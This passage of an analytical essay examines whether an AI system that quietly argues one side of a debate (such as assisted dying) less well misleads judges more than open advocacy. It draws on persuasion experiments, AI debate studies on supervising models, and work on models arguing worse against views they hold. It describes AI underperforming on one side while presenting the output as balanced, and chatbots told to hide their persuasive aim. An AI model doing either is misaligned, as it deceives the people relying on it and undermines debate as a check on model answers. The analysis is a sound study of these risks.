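Harris and colleagues tested their account on 95 students at Cardiff University. The students read an application from a fictional student, James, and rated from 0 to 100 whether he should get a place to study mathematics. Then they read a reference and rated him again. Ratings fell when his mathematics teacher wrote only that James was punctual and always did his best to look smart. The same remark raised ratings when it followed strong praise of his mathematical ability. It had no reliable effect when it came alone from a tutor who saw him once a term.

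The students also estimated how likely the referee was to stay silent if James was a good mathematician and if he was not. Ratings calculated from these estimates correlated moderately with the students' actual ratings (r = 0.43).

As the contrast with the tutor shows, readers drew a conclusion from the teacher's silence because they thought he would know. Similarly, a judge who believes that an AI system knows almost every published argument about assisted dying has more reason to infer that a side is weak when the system makes a thin case for it than when a hurried columnist does. A system's reputation for ability therefore makes a hidden handicap more misleading.

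### Experiments with weak evidence

A letter of reference has only one author, but McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), in *When negative evidence increases confidence*, studied people who heard both sides of a dispute. Across four experiments, a case that people independently judged to be weak support for one side often made listeners more confident in the other. This was more likely when the first case had been strong, and the panel also read the strong case first. In Harris and colleagues' summary, listeners apparently think "If that's the best they can do" and then move towards the opponent.

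Whether listeners reason this way should depend on what they expect of the speaker. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this with a game about five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. A judge had to decide whether their average length was above or below five inches. Two contestants could see the sticks, and each showed the judge one. The judge knew that one contestant won if the judge said "longer" and the other if the judge said "shorter". If the contestant who wants "longer" shows a six-inch stick, it seems to support that answer because it is above the midpoint. But if that is the longest stick, the other four are six inches or less, and the average is probably below five.

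Barnett and colleagues asked 723 participants which stick they expected a contestant to show, then had them act as judges. About two-thirds expected the strongest stick. When a contestant showed weak evidence, these participants moved against that contestant, to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The rest stayed at 50.1.

This is the closest experimental match to the worked example, because the same weak evidence had opposite implications for people with different beliefs about effort. It doesn't show that those beliefs caused the difference, because Barnett and colleagues measured expectations without manipulating them, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much attention they paid. They also note that everyone in the game knew the full range of possible stick lengths, whereas people seldom know how strong the best argument for a position could be. A third of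 participants did not expect the strongest evidence even from a contestant with an open incentive to show it. The share who would expect it from one AI system writing both sides of a debate could be larger or smaller.

Other experiments suggest that weak evidence for a claim can lower belief in it even when people infer nothing about the speaker. About a month before the 2010 US congressional elections, Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman asked 98 people how likely the Republicans were to win the House of Representatives. Some read only that elections were coming, while others also read that a Republican in a close Colorado race had won the endorsement of the state's largest newspaper (Scharfenberg, *The "Weak Evidence Effect"*, 2011). A separate group had judged that the endorsement supported a Republican win. Yet those who read about it put the chance of a Republican win at 56.3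 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 64.8 for those who didn't, according to NHPR's *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?* (2013).

The effect persisted when money was at stake. Participants could take a guaranteed $10 or a bet that paid $30 if the Republicans won, and those who had read about the endorsement were less likely to bet. Brown University (2011) reports the same pattern for hybrid cars, where mentioning a $250 tax credit made people less optimistic that the cars would spread.

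Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman think this happens because people concentrate on the one cause in front of them and fail to consider others. Someone who hears no reason tends to supply her own, which is probably better than the weak one. The paper's abstract, which appears in the online discussion *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, says that the second experiment ruled out the explanation that weak evidence implies the absence of stronger evidence. Several commenters in that discussion were unconvinced. They replied that people usually offer their best evidence for a claim, so it can be rational to lower one's estimate when that evidence is poor.

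The disagreement matters for the judge who knows about the handicap. If weak cases do harm only through the inference about effort, telling her about the handicap removes the harm, and she ends at 43%, as she should. If they also crowd out better reasons that she would have thought of herself, she may end below 43% even with a full explanation. Sloman suggested that in political argument, stressing an opponent's weakest point could undermine the whole position. He and Fernbach also said that people such as jurors and scientists often do weigh several pieces of evidence, and their experiments concerned predictions, not moral positions. But if the effect extends to debates like the panel's, four weak bullet points with an honest warning could leave B worse off than no bullet points at all.

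## The case that a hidden handicap is no worse than open advocacy

Someone can agree that the panel's debate on assisted dying was flawed and still think a leaflet would have served the panel worse. The most practical reason to think so is that open advocates, especially AI ones, may change more minds.

### How far one-sided AI persuasion moves people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 UK adults talk to one of 19 AI models that argued for a position on a political issue. On average, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points, compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. They also tested 200-word messages written by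 GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, which are closer to a leaflet, and these moved opinion by 6 to 7 points.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI models with skilled people. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. After talking to an AI, 48% of the people who had initially opposed the position supported it.

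These experiments measured one-sided persuasion, but not quite open advocacy. Participants in the 2026 experiments did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and the most effective instructions from the 2025 study told the model to hide its aim. Election experiments by Lin, Rand and colleagues came closer to open advocacy. A model argued for a candidate in the United States, Canada or Poland to people who knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). In the United States it moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Opinions about presidential candidates are probably harder to move than opinions about a policy.

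*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the most direct test of openness. A chatbot argued for a policy to 1,500 UK adults. It moved people by 12.6 points when they saw no label and by 13.1 points when a prominent label identified it as an AI. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, which stated the position it would argue for and its method, and told it to conceal its goal. That group moved by 6.3 points.

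Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented the conversation to all three groups as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy". A leaflet's reader knows roughly as much, but a leaflet does not include an order to conceal its purpose. The effect of ordinary open advocacy by a chatbot may therefore lie anywhere between 6.3 and 12.6 points, and the two figures do not cleanly separate open advocacy from covert persuasion. Both may also be high, because the experiment used issues on which earlier participants had changed their views a good deal.

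None of these studies included a handicapped debate, but the 2026 experiments allow a rough guess at how much a handicap would matter. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to human speed and cut its replies from an average of 294 words to 55. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and moved people by 4.2 points less. If this restricted AI debated an unrestricted one, and each side's effect simply offset the other's, the debate would tilt opinion by about 4 points, compared with about 14 for the unrestricted AI alone. Even the chatbot that revealed its instructions moved people by more than 4 points, and a debate with a milder handicap would move them by less.

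This is a serious reason to worry more about open advocates, but the guess leaves out what a judge infers from a weak case. Participants in these experiments heard one speaker at a time, so they could not conclude from one side's short replies that it had little to say. Judges of a handicapped debate might well conclude this, as many players did in Barnett and colleagues' stick game, and the tilt would then be larger than 4 points.

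A shift in opinion is also a poor measure of harm. If a panel member moves ten points because she has learned accurate facts about how assisted dying works in other countries, she is better off, and a full-effort debate could move her just as far. A better measure is the distance between her final view and the view she would have reached after a full-effort debate. By that measure, the leaflet in the worked example did less damage than the handicapped debate only if readers discounted more than a quarter of its effect. The persuasion experiments do not measure this distance for either handicapped debates or open advocacy. However, 29.7% of the claims in the most persuasive settings of the 2025 study were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average, which is a bad sign for open advocacy.

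Open advocates also have rivals. Suppose half a country talks to a chatbot that argues for assisted dying, and the other half talks to an equally capable one that argues against it. Average opinion will hardly change, even if each conversation moves people by ten points. Now suppose everyone consults the same debating system, and it moves each person two points in the same direction. Average opinion shifts by two points, and the losing side does not know there is anything to answer. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could tilt public contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models.

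Real campaigns seldom have equal money or reach, so their effects only partly cancel. Those effects may also fade with time. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months, but a system that people consult every week could keep renewing the effect of its bias. Neither cancellation nor fading protects a panel that hears one advocate and votes the same afternoon. The objection largely succeeds in that situation, because a capable open advocate probably does more damage than a mildly uneven debate.

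### A weak voice or none

Even a poor case shows the judge that a position exists. The bullet point about pressure on disabled patients gives a panel member something to search for and a group of people to ask. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth gives another reason to value dissent in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. She says that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that one person who challenges it liberates the others, even if that person is wrong. Four weak bullet points might therefore help the panel more than their content alone would.

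But Nemeth was talking about people who mean what they say. She thinks a devil's advocate, who argues an assigned position, is far less useful than a true dissenter. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives her account of an experiment comparing the two. Each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. A third person, B, either agreed or argued for a high award. When B dissented, some participants believed B meant it, while others believed the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B made the same arguments in both conditions. The participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted how many were their own and how many repeated what they had heard or read.

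A devil's advocate seems mainly to prompt people to shore up the view they already hold. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report this from an earlier comparison in which nobody knew the advocate's real opinion. In a new experiment, they varied whether the group knew that opinion and whether it matched the assigned position, and they measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. Authentic dissent did better than every version of the devil's advocate, including one known to believe the assigned position.

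An AI system that writes both sides of a debate is a devil's advocate for each. Its half-hearted case against assisted dying may lead panel members who already support the change to rehearse their reasons for it. They could finish more confident than readers of the leaflet without having thought any harder about the opposing view. But full-effort debates have the same weakness, because their advocates also argue assigned positions, and B's arguments were no worse when they were assigned. Nemeth's research therefore counts against AI debate in general more than against handicaps. It also concerns people in groups with a clear majority, and a panel member reading alone may not sense one.

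Experiments by Landes and colleagues tested bad arguments more directly, and found that an AI adviser's recommendation did worse with absurd reasons than with none. When the adviser gave no reasons, participants moved 6.94 points towards the option it recommended, on a 100-point scale. When it gave absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold cheaply, they moved 6.93 points away from it. The researchers had not predicted this reversal when they registered the study, and the panel's bullet points are thin but not ridiculous, so they may backfire less or not at all.

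Mentioning that an opposing view exists is also of little use unless the judge looks into it, and a balanced format discourages judges from doing so. People on a panel about assisted dying hardly need to be told that some people oppose it.

The objection is stronger on unfamiliar questions. A judge who has never considered whether it would be good to create an immense population of barely happy minds may learn from one weak paragraph in a handicapped debate that some ethical theories condemn it. She might never have learned this from an enthusiast's leaflet, so the debate is plausibly better here. Disclosing the gap and naming the opposing theories would be better still, because it would give her the same lead without the false impression.

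### Handicaps that nobody intended

Many handicaps look like faults to be repaired, as in a thermometer that reads two degrees low, rather than deception. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, citing earlier work on manipulation, write that covert influence is objectionable because its purpose is concealed. If developers tried to build a fair system and never noticed that it leaned to one side, they had no such purpose to conceal. A campaigner who sets out to change votes then seems more at fault than they are.

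Unintended influence is easy to find. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, describes an experiment from early 2024 by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and others, in which people discussed politics with several language models. The researchers told the models to converse and include their own subjective thoughts, and did not tell them to persuade anyone. People still became up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. In their election experiments, Lin and colleagues instructed the model to rely on facts, yet it made more inaccurate claims for right-wing candidates in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, single out this difference, which presumably nobody planned, as a concern.

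If nobody intended the handicap, that answers only the objections that depend on intent. The panel still draws the same false inference from the balanced format, whether the handicap was deliberate or an accident of training data.

A debate can also lose its authority without anyone intending to handicap a side. Suppose a loose part makes a counting machine drop one ballot in ten from a single district. Nobody has rigged the election, but if the result is close, the losers have no reason to accept it until there is a recount. In *Cronic*, too, the presumption of unfairness did not depend on the lawyer's motives. Stray's standard for chatbots doesn't depend on the developer's intentions either. He thinks a shift towards one candidate may be legitimate, or even desirable, if better arguments caused it, and unacceptable if the chatbot omitted key information or perspectives.

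The objection is right about blame. If nobody knew about the handicap, and nobody could reasonably have found it, then nobody lied to the panel, and a campaigner who knowingly prints a false statistic has behaved worse than the developer. An innocent handicap is not worse conduct than open advocacy, but it can still do more damage to the standing of the panel's verdict.

People do seem to react to purpose. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who had read the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable than those who saw only the AI label, and they supported stronger penalties against the campaign. They may have objected to the aim, to the order to conceal it, or to both. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not ask them about a system that had biased the conversation by accident.

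A developer that handicaps one side by accident is innocent only until it discovers the problem. A grocer whose scale has always read slightly heavy is making an honest mistake until he learns of it. If he keeps using the scale after that, he is cheating his customers, even though he never tampered with it. Likewise, if a developer's own tests show that its system argues worse against assisted dying than for it, and the developer keeps presenting the two cases as equals, it is choosing to leave users with a belief it knows to be false. The comparison with open advocacy then changes, because a campaigner at least tells readers which side the leaflet is on.

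Ignorance is also a weaker excuse when checking would have been easy. A developer that never compares its system's answers to opposite requests cannot claim the imbalance was unforeseeable, and its conduct falls somewhere between the honest grocer's and the dishonest one's.

Developers usually know about a handicap only in general terms. A developer may find that cases against assisted dying come out weaker in one comparison out of ten without knowing whether the panel's debate was affected. It cannot correct that debate, and retraining may take months, but it can warn everyone in a sentence. A developer might also have a reason to stay silent, such as hiding the details of a safeguard from people who would exploit it, but that reason would have to justify misleading the judge as well as limiting the argument.

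### Equal effort when the merits are unequal

Critics of journalism call it false balance when coverage gives two sides equal weight but the evidence favours one. If a news programme gives five minutes to a climate scientist and five to someone who denies that people are warming the planet, viewers may conclude that experts are evenly divided. By the same reasoning, a debate that presents both sides with equal force misleads the judge whenever one side is much better, and a system that makes the weak side sound weak helps her.

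The objection is right about equal force, but a full-effort debate does not aim for it. An advocate who tries as hard as possible to defend a flat earth will still struggle to explain why the earth casts a round shadow on the moon, and the judge learns from that struggle.

Stray makes a related distinction between fair treatment and equal merit. He proposes that an AI system should answer a controversial question so that the largest possible share of people on each side would say the answer fairly includes their view, with that share equal on both sides. He bases this standard on the equal dignity of the people involved, not on their views being equivalent. An answer that meets the standard may still be very persuasive, and he wants people to change their minds after seeing the best arguments and counter-arguments.

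A news editor who thinks a climate denier's case is worthless can honestly avoid false balance by declining to stage the debate or by telling viewers how few climate scientists accept that case. She cannot honestly cut the denier's answers until he sounds foolish and then broadcast the result as an even-handed interview. A developer who secretly handicaps the weaker side does something similar. The developer must also already know which side is weaker, and the panel wanted help deciding exactly that about assisted dying.

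A capable advocate making a full effort can make a bad position look good. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that participants' sense of having been lied to was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). With both sides making a full effort, a system arguing for a flat earth could produce dozens of confident claims, and a judge who could not check them might wrongly think the debate was close. The opposing advocate is supposed to prevent this by exposing the errors, but participants in these experiments had no such help, so the results cannot show how well it would work.

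The other difficulty is deciding which questions should have two sides and which positions get an advocate, which an instruction to make equal efforts does not settle. Merely holding a debate about the shape of the earth suggests that the matter is open. Stray would represent only significant positions, meaning those that many people hold or, perhaps, that affect many people. This test may work well enough for elections, but popularity is a poor guide to moral truth. In a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery, the case against it might have failed the test, unless whoever applied it counted enslaved people among those affected.

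### Where the two camps disagree about facts

Evidence could settle much of the remaining disagreement. People who think a hidden handicap is worse expect readers to discount a leaflet heavily once they know who wrote it, while their opponents expect it to keep most of its effect. They also disagree about whether judges notice a handicap. If judges can usually recognise a half-hearted case, the handicap does not stay hidden for long and the debate gains little undeserved trust. The two sides also disagree about how often AI systems argue one side worse than they could, and by how much. If such handicaps are rare or slight, open advocacy is the larger practical problem, even though a severe handicap could badly mislead a judge.

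## Whether audiences discount open advocates and notice hidden imbalance

The leaflet on assisted dying carries a campaign's name, so its reader can discount it. In the worked example, she had to discount more than a quarter of the leaflet's effect for it to mislead her less than the handicapped debate. Research on persuasion gives a rough idea of whether real readers do this and how much an advocate gains by appearing to consider both sides.

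### Advocates who mention the other side

Psychologists call a message one-sided if it gives only the arguments for its conclusion, and two-sided if it also mentions arguments against. A two-sided message is refutational if it answers those opposing arguments. For example, a refutational leaflet might mention critics' fear that disabled patients would be pressured and then describe the safeguards that would protect them, while a nonrefutational leaflet would only mention the fear.

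Daniel O'Keefe combined 107 studies comparing one-sided and two-sided messages, with 20,111 participants over 50 years, according to the blog post *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. Outside advertising, he found that messages that answered opposing arguments were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided ones, while messages that mentioned opposing arguments without answering them were about as credible as one-sided ones but less persuasive. In advertising, answering objections made no significant difference, though few studies had tested this. *Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) found the same order of persuasiveness across 17 messages, so the result doesn't depend on one well-written text.

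One explanation, the discounting hypothesis, is that people take a speaker who ignores obvious objections to be biased and give the message less weight. This can't be the full explanation, because a message that raises objections without rebutting them is just as candid about them and still persuades less than a one-sided message. The rebuttal itself seems to account for much of the persuasive effect. *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* distinguishes between advocates who only support their own view and advocates who attack the plausibility of the opposing one, and a refutational message can do both.

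A refutational message also resembles a rigged debate, because its writer chooses the objections, words them and answers them. No opponent gets to say that the writer picked the easy objections or that the answers fail. The panel's debate worked in much the same way, since both halves answered the objections to assisted dying that they raised, and the text could pass for a refutational leaflet if its two headings were removed.

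If the comparison holds, a handicapped debate's effect depends on how it handles objections. A debate that answers each objection as soon as it raises it should persuade more than a plain one-sided leaflet. If it instead states a few objections briefly and leaves them unanswered, it is closer to a nonrefutational message and should persuade less than the leaflet. Two debates could give the same four objections to assisted dying, but only the one that answers them would fit the claim that apparent balance increases influence.

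These studies of message sidedness compared messages from a single speaker arguing for a conclusion, and none of the speakers claimed to be staging a debate. When a campaigner rebuts objections, readers can still see that he is taking a side, and a wary reader may wonder whether he picked weak objections. The panel had less reason to suspect this, because the debate appeared to have an advocate for each side. A balanced format may therefore gain more trust than a leaflet that rebuts objections, but these studies can't show how much more.

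The gain from rebuttal may also be modest. A later review covered 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, including whether to use one-sided or two-sided messages. It found statistically significant differences between the alternatives, but concluded that these choices don't make much difference to persuasiveness.

### What openness costs an advocate

This evidence can't tell us how much readers discount what an open advocate says. The gap between a refutational message, which raises objections and answers them, and a one-sided one reflects both the trust a speaker gains by mentioning objections and the persuasiveness of the answers. Both speakers are also partisan, so readers may be discounting both.

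Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment comes closer. Reading the chatbot's instructions halved its effect, which is twice the one-quarter discount required in the worked example about the leaflet. The full discount could be larger, because even people who hadn't read the instructions knew that a campaign was behind the conversation and may already have discounted what the chatbot said. It could also be much smaller, if readers were reacting to the chatbot's instruction to conceal its goal and not to ordinary partisanship. The experiment therefore makes a discount of more than a quarter plausible but doesn't establish it.

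A reader who knows that a speaker is an AI still doesn't know which conclusion it favours, so she can become more cautious in general but cannot correct for a bias in a particular direction. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025), people debated language models on topics of their own choosing, such as whether the UK should legalise cannabis, and were more critical of a model's arguments when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, however, found almost no effect from an AI label. The results may differ because the tasks did, and the first study included only 38 debates between a person and a model, so its result needs repeating.

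The debates also show that an open opponent can change minds. De Wynter and Yuan gave one version of the model formal debating rules and told it to take the side opposite the user's. Afterward, 11% of the people who argued with this version said they had changed their position, compared with 3% of those who argued with ordinary ChatGPT. The participants had chosen topics on which many of them held strong opinions, and they knew their opponent was arguing against them.

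Discounting may also wear off. A reader can dismiss a leaflet on the day she reads it, then months later remember the argument but forget where it came from. Psychologists call this delayed gain in influence the sleeper effect, and have studied when it is most likely. It would not affect a panel that votes the same afternoon, but a citizen who reads the leaflet in spring and votes in autumn is more exposed, because she may discount the argument less by the time she votes.

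A handicapped debate may also make its audience harder to persuade later. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, trace research on resistance to persuasion to William McGuire's work on inoculation in the 1960s. McGuire found that people who had first met a weak form of an opposing message were better able to resist later appeals. Four weak bullet points against assisted dying might have this effect on the panel. If a capable opponent of the change addressed the members a month later, they might be harder to persuade than people who had read only a one-sided leaflet, because they would think they had already heard these arguments and seen them answered. A leaflet that raised and rebutted opposing arguments could also inoculate its readers, but they would know that a supporter of assisted dying had chosen how strongly to present those arguments.

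### What a second advocate adds

Experiments on AI debate show how much judges gain when a second advocate argues back. In one, Americans with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease and about climate change. Some judges heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides, and others talked to one adviser who argued for a single answer, which might be wrong. GPT-4o played all the advisers. Judges who heard a debate were 10.0 percentage points more accurate on the COVID-19 claims and 3.8 points on the climate claims.

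The gain on COVID-19 was about 15 points for people with mainstream beliefs and 5 for sceptics, although the researchers could not rule out that this difference was due to chance. Debaters relied on conflicting evidence for about two-thirds of the claims, while single advisers did so for roughly half. As Irving and colleagues hoped, an opponent seems to bring out evidence that a lone adviser has no reason to mention.

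But the researchers wanted both debaters to argue their sides properly, so the 10 points measure the value of adding an opponent who makes a full effort, not one who holds back. Adding an opponent who holds back could make the judge less accurate than if she had heard one adviser alone. With one adviser, she knows that nobody has answered it, but after hearing a weak answer she may conclude, as in the worked example, that no better one exists.

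Other experiments suggest that the quality of the opposition matters a lot. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), non-experts judging debates between the most persuasive models were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for judges without such help. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compared human and AI debaters on questions about a story. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between humans and 74% after hearing one human adviser. This advantage disappeared with AI debaters, when judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after hearing one adviser.

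The AI debaters in that experiment argued poorly. They quoted the story less than half as densely as the human debaters did, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for humans. This is some of the best evidence that debate needs capable advocates, but it isn't evidence about a handicap, because both debaters were weak. When both sides argue badly, the judge misses good reasons on each side, and her errors need not favour either answer. A handicap removes good reasons from only one side, so it pushes every judge toward the other side's answer.

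Judges of the human debates in the same experiment were overconfident, even though each debater had an opponent who was trying to win. When judges were at least 95% sure of their answer, they were right only 88% of the time.

*When does debate help a weak judge* reports tests in which one AI model proposed an answer to a problem in code, logic or mathematics, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. Debate made the judge much less likely to accept a wrong answer, because the critic could point to something specific, such as a test case that the proposed code failed. It did not change how often the judge rejected a right answer. If moral debates work similarly, handicapping "The case against" removes the check that would have stopped the panel from accepting a bad "case for".

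Elasky and Nakasako also tested debate on coding and reasoning problems with strong debaters and weak judges, and their results were less favourable. Debate did worse than a single adviser in 11 of 16 conditions. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible, and reading the debate strengthened this tendency. Judges who saw only the debaters' answers, not their arguments, did at least as well as the others. Debate did harm when neither advocate supplied the correction the judge needed. A hidden handicap could create the same situation, on purpose or by accident, by silencing the one advocate who would have supplied it.

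Some experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022), people did about as well without debate as they did after reading arguments for competing answers and a round of counter-arguments. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 192 people consulted a language model about difficult questions with two possible answers. Those who also read a single round of AI-written arguments for each answer were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not. The model alone was right 75% of the time.

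If these null results hold and a debate adds little to a judge's accuracy, there is little gain for a handicap to remove. But the debate would still give the panel's vote more authority, whether or not it had helped the members judge accurately. Accuracy scores also don't measure what the members learn about the view they reject.

Checking the debate for herself may not protect a sceptical panel member. In a larger experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers read a model's answers to questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and an invented language called Lojban, then researched each answer online. They became more confident in the model's answers after doing the research, even when those answers were wrong. A panel member who has just read a strong case for assisted dying and a thin case against might likewise search the internet and find mostly support for what she now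 believes.

### Whether readers see an imbalance

Hidden steering would matter little if people could tell when one side was being treated unfairly. In *Differential Bias*, Palomino, Potthast and colleagues (2022) tested how well readers can see that a text is one-sided. They built short texts of four arguments each, taken from an online debating site, on topics such as tidal energy and the death penalty. Some texts had two arguments for a position and two against, some had three on one side and one on the other, and some had all four on the same side. 571 workers on a crowdsourcing site read the texts in pairs and decided which was more biased.

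In half the tasks, workers began without help. Later, as a hint, the researchers asked them which text had more arguments for and which had more against. Finally, the workers had to label every argument as for or against before answering, and the screen coloured the arguments to match. The other tasks ran in the opposite order, starting with the most help. Before starting those tasks, workers read an explanation of why balance matters and passed a test on labelling arguments.

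| Help with the question | Correct without training | Correct with training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 58% |
| Asked which text had more arguments for and against | 55% | 67% |
| Labelled every argument first | 64% | 74% |

The 38% is a poor score, because guessing among the three possible answers (the first text is more biased, the second is, or they are equally biased) would be right about a third of the time. Untrained workers had trouble even with the starkest contrast, between a text that argued a single side and one that was evenly split. They answered correctly in 45% of judgements on one question and 55% on another.

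They also saw bias that was not there. On the two questions where both texts were evenly split, untrained workers without help answered correctly only 27% and 33% of the time. Judges of AI debates who made this mistake would give the weaker side of a fair debate too much credit.

Training seems to help, though probably less than the table suggests, because workers in the trained group had to pass the labelling test first, which would have excluded some of the people who were worst at the task. Skill at labelling mattered a good deal in both groups. Among untrained workers, those who could usually tell arguments for a position from arguments against it spotted the more biased text 59% of the time on average, compared with 31% for the rest. Formal education made no measurable difference, so a panel of graduates might do no better than anyone else.

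Many workers judged the texts on something other than balance, some on emotional tone and others on how factual they sounded. One wrongly picked a text about tidal energy as the more biased because it covered megawatts and cables while the other text was easier to read. A handicapped case written in calm, fair-sounding prose might reassure readers like these, even with its best argument missing.

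The panel's task was harder than the workers' in some ways. Palomino and colleagues told the workers to look for bias and gave them two texts to compare, whereas the panel read one debate while considering a different question. The researchers also excluded workers who rushed. But they kept every argument to two or three sentences, which removed a clue the panel had, since three developed arguments visibly take up more room than four bullet points. A handicap that crude may be easier to notice than the imbalances in this experiment.

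A subtle handicap would be harder to notice. Palomino and colleagues measured imbalance as the difference between the number of arguments on each side. The panel's debate had three arguments for and four against, so it scores one, the lowest score possible with seven arguments, and the handicapped side has the extra argument. A system that gave both sides four paragraphs of equal length but left out one side's best argument would look perfectly balanced.

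### From a thin case to a suspected handicap

To detect a handicap, a judge must notice that one case is thin and also realise that the advocate could have done better.

A reader who notices that one side's case is weak, but doesn't suspect its advocate of holding back, can end up worse off than a reader who doesn't notice the weakness at all. In the worked example, the evidence supported 43%. A reader who skimmed both halves and thought they looked about equal would have stayed near 50%, while the judge who saw a weak case and assumed full effort reached 25%. Palomino and colleagues suggest tools that highlight how arguments divide between the two sides. In a debate with a hidden handicap, such a tool could draw more attention to the weak case and lead more readers to wrongly conclude that the evidence for that side is weak, unless it also gave them a reason to suspect the advocate.

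People may find it easier to judge the parts of a debate than the whole. De Wynter and Yuan asked five professional annotators to assess the arguments in the debates in their study and say who won. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement after allowing for chance, the annotators reached 0.86 on questions about individual arguments, such as whether a speaker had given relevant reasons, but only 0.41 on the winner. Trained readers might well agree that the panel's bullet points lack support, then disagree about whether the case against assisted dying had lost on its merits.

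### An experiment that would settle the comparison

None of these experiments compares a hidden handicap with open advocacy or a disclosed gap. Researchers could do this by randomly assigning judges to five groups. In the simplest version, every group gets a full-effort case for position A, and only the treatment of position B changes.

| Group | What the judges read | What they learn about it |
|---|---|---|
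| Full-effort debate | The strongest case for A and for B | It is a debate |
| Hidden handicap | The strongest case for A and a reduced case for B | It is a debate |
| Disclosed gap | The same text as the hidden-handicap group | The system argued B with limits |
| Open advocacy | The case for A alone | The writer is campaigning for A |
| Unsigned advocacy | The case for A alone | Nothing about the writer |

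Everyone would rate the two positions before and after reading. Moral questions otherwise lack a benchmark, so the full-effort group's average would serve as one. If the hidden-handicap group ended further from that average than the open-advocacy group did, the handicap would have misled people more. The difference between the signed and unsigned leaflets would show how much readers discount a known partisan. Comparing the two groups that read the same handicapped text would show how much harm comes from hiding the handicap.

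The benchmark is only as good as the full-effort cases, so the researchers could ask committed supporters of each position to improve the system's case until they were satisfied with it, which is close to what Mill wanted. They would also need to use many questions and handicap each side equally often, so that an unusually strong position was not mistaken for an effect of the format. Some of the handicapped cases should be only slightly weaker than the originals and others much weaker, because how the debate and the leaflet rank may depend on how severe the handicap is.

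The differences may be small, so the experiment would need many people. If judges' final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, the researchers would need about 1,090 people per group, or roughly 5,450 across the five groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups. Hackenburg and colleagues' study of 77,000 people was many times larger.

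To measure whether people notice, the researchers should first ask an open question, such as whether anything about the debate seemed odd, because asking directly about bias would suggest the idea to readers. They should also ask the full-effort group. If 40% of the hidden-handicap group suspected the system had held back, but so did 35% of the full-effort group, readers would hardly be detecting the handicap.

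Barnett and colleagues' stick game did not establish whether expectations about effort cause people to turn against a weak case. Here the researchers could test this by telling some judges that the system tries equally hard for both sides and telling others nothing. A few weeks later, every group could hear a real opponent of position A. If the hidden-handicap group was the hardest to persuade, that would suggest the weak case had inoculated them. The researchers should then show those participants the full-effort debate and explain what they had read the first time.

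## Whether AI systems already argue one side worse without saying so

In such an experiment, the researchers would create the handicap themselves. Outside the laboratory, the danger depends on whether AI systems already argue one side worse than they could. That is hard to establish because nobody can see the better case a system did not write. In the two studies that come close, researchers had the same models argue opposite sides of contested questions, without asking them to favour either side, and compared the results.

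### Models arguing against their own views

Carro and colleagues found in 2025 that models were more persuasive when they argued for positions they already favoured. To learn what the models favoured, they collected 300 questions without agreed answers, most of them short scenarios in which someone must choose between two actions. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times, requesting a clear stance in at most 50 words, and took each model's most common answer as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model changed its answer, leaving 145.

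Carro and colleagues count any stable answer as a belief, and they call their own method relatively weak. Discarding unstable answers also removed the questions on which the models leaned least clearly to one side. These results may not apply to the panel's debate if a system's view of assisted dying changes with the wording of the question.

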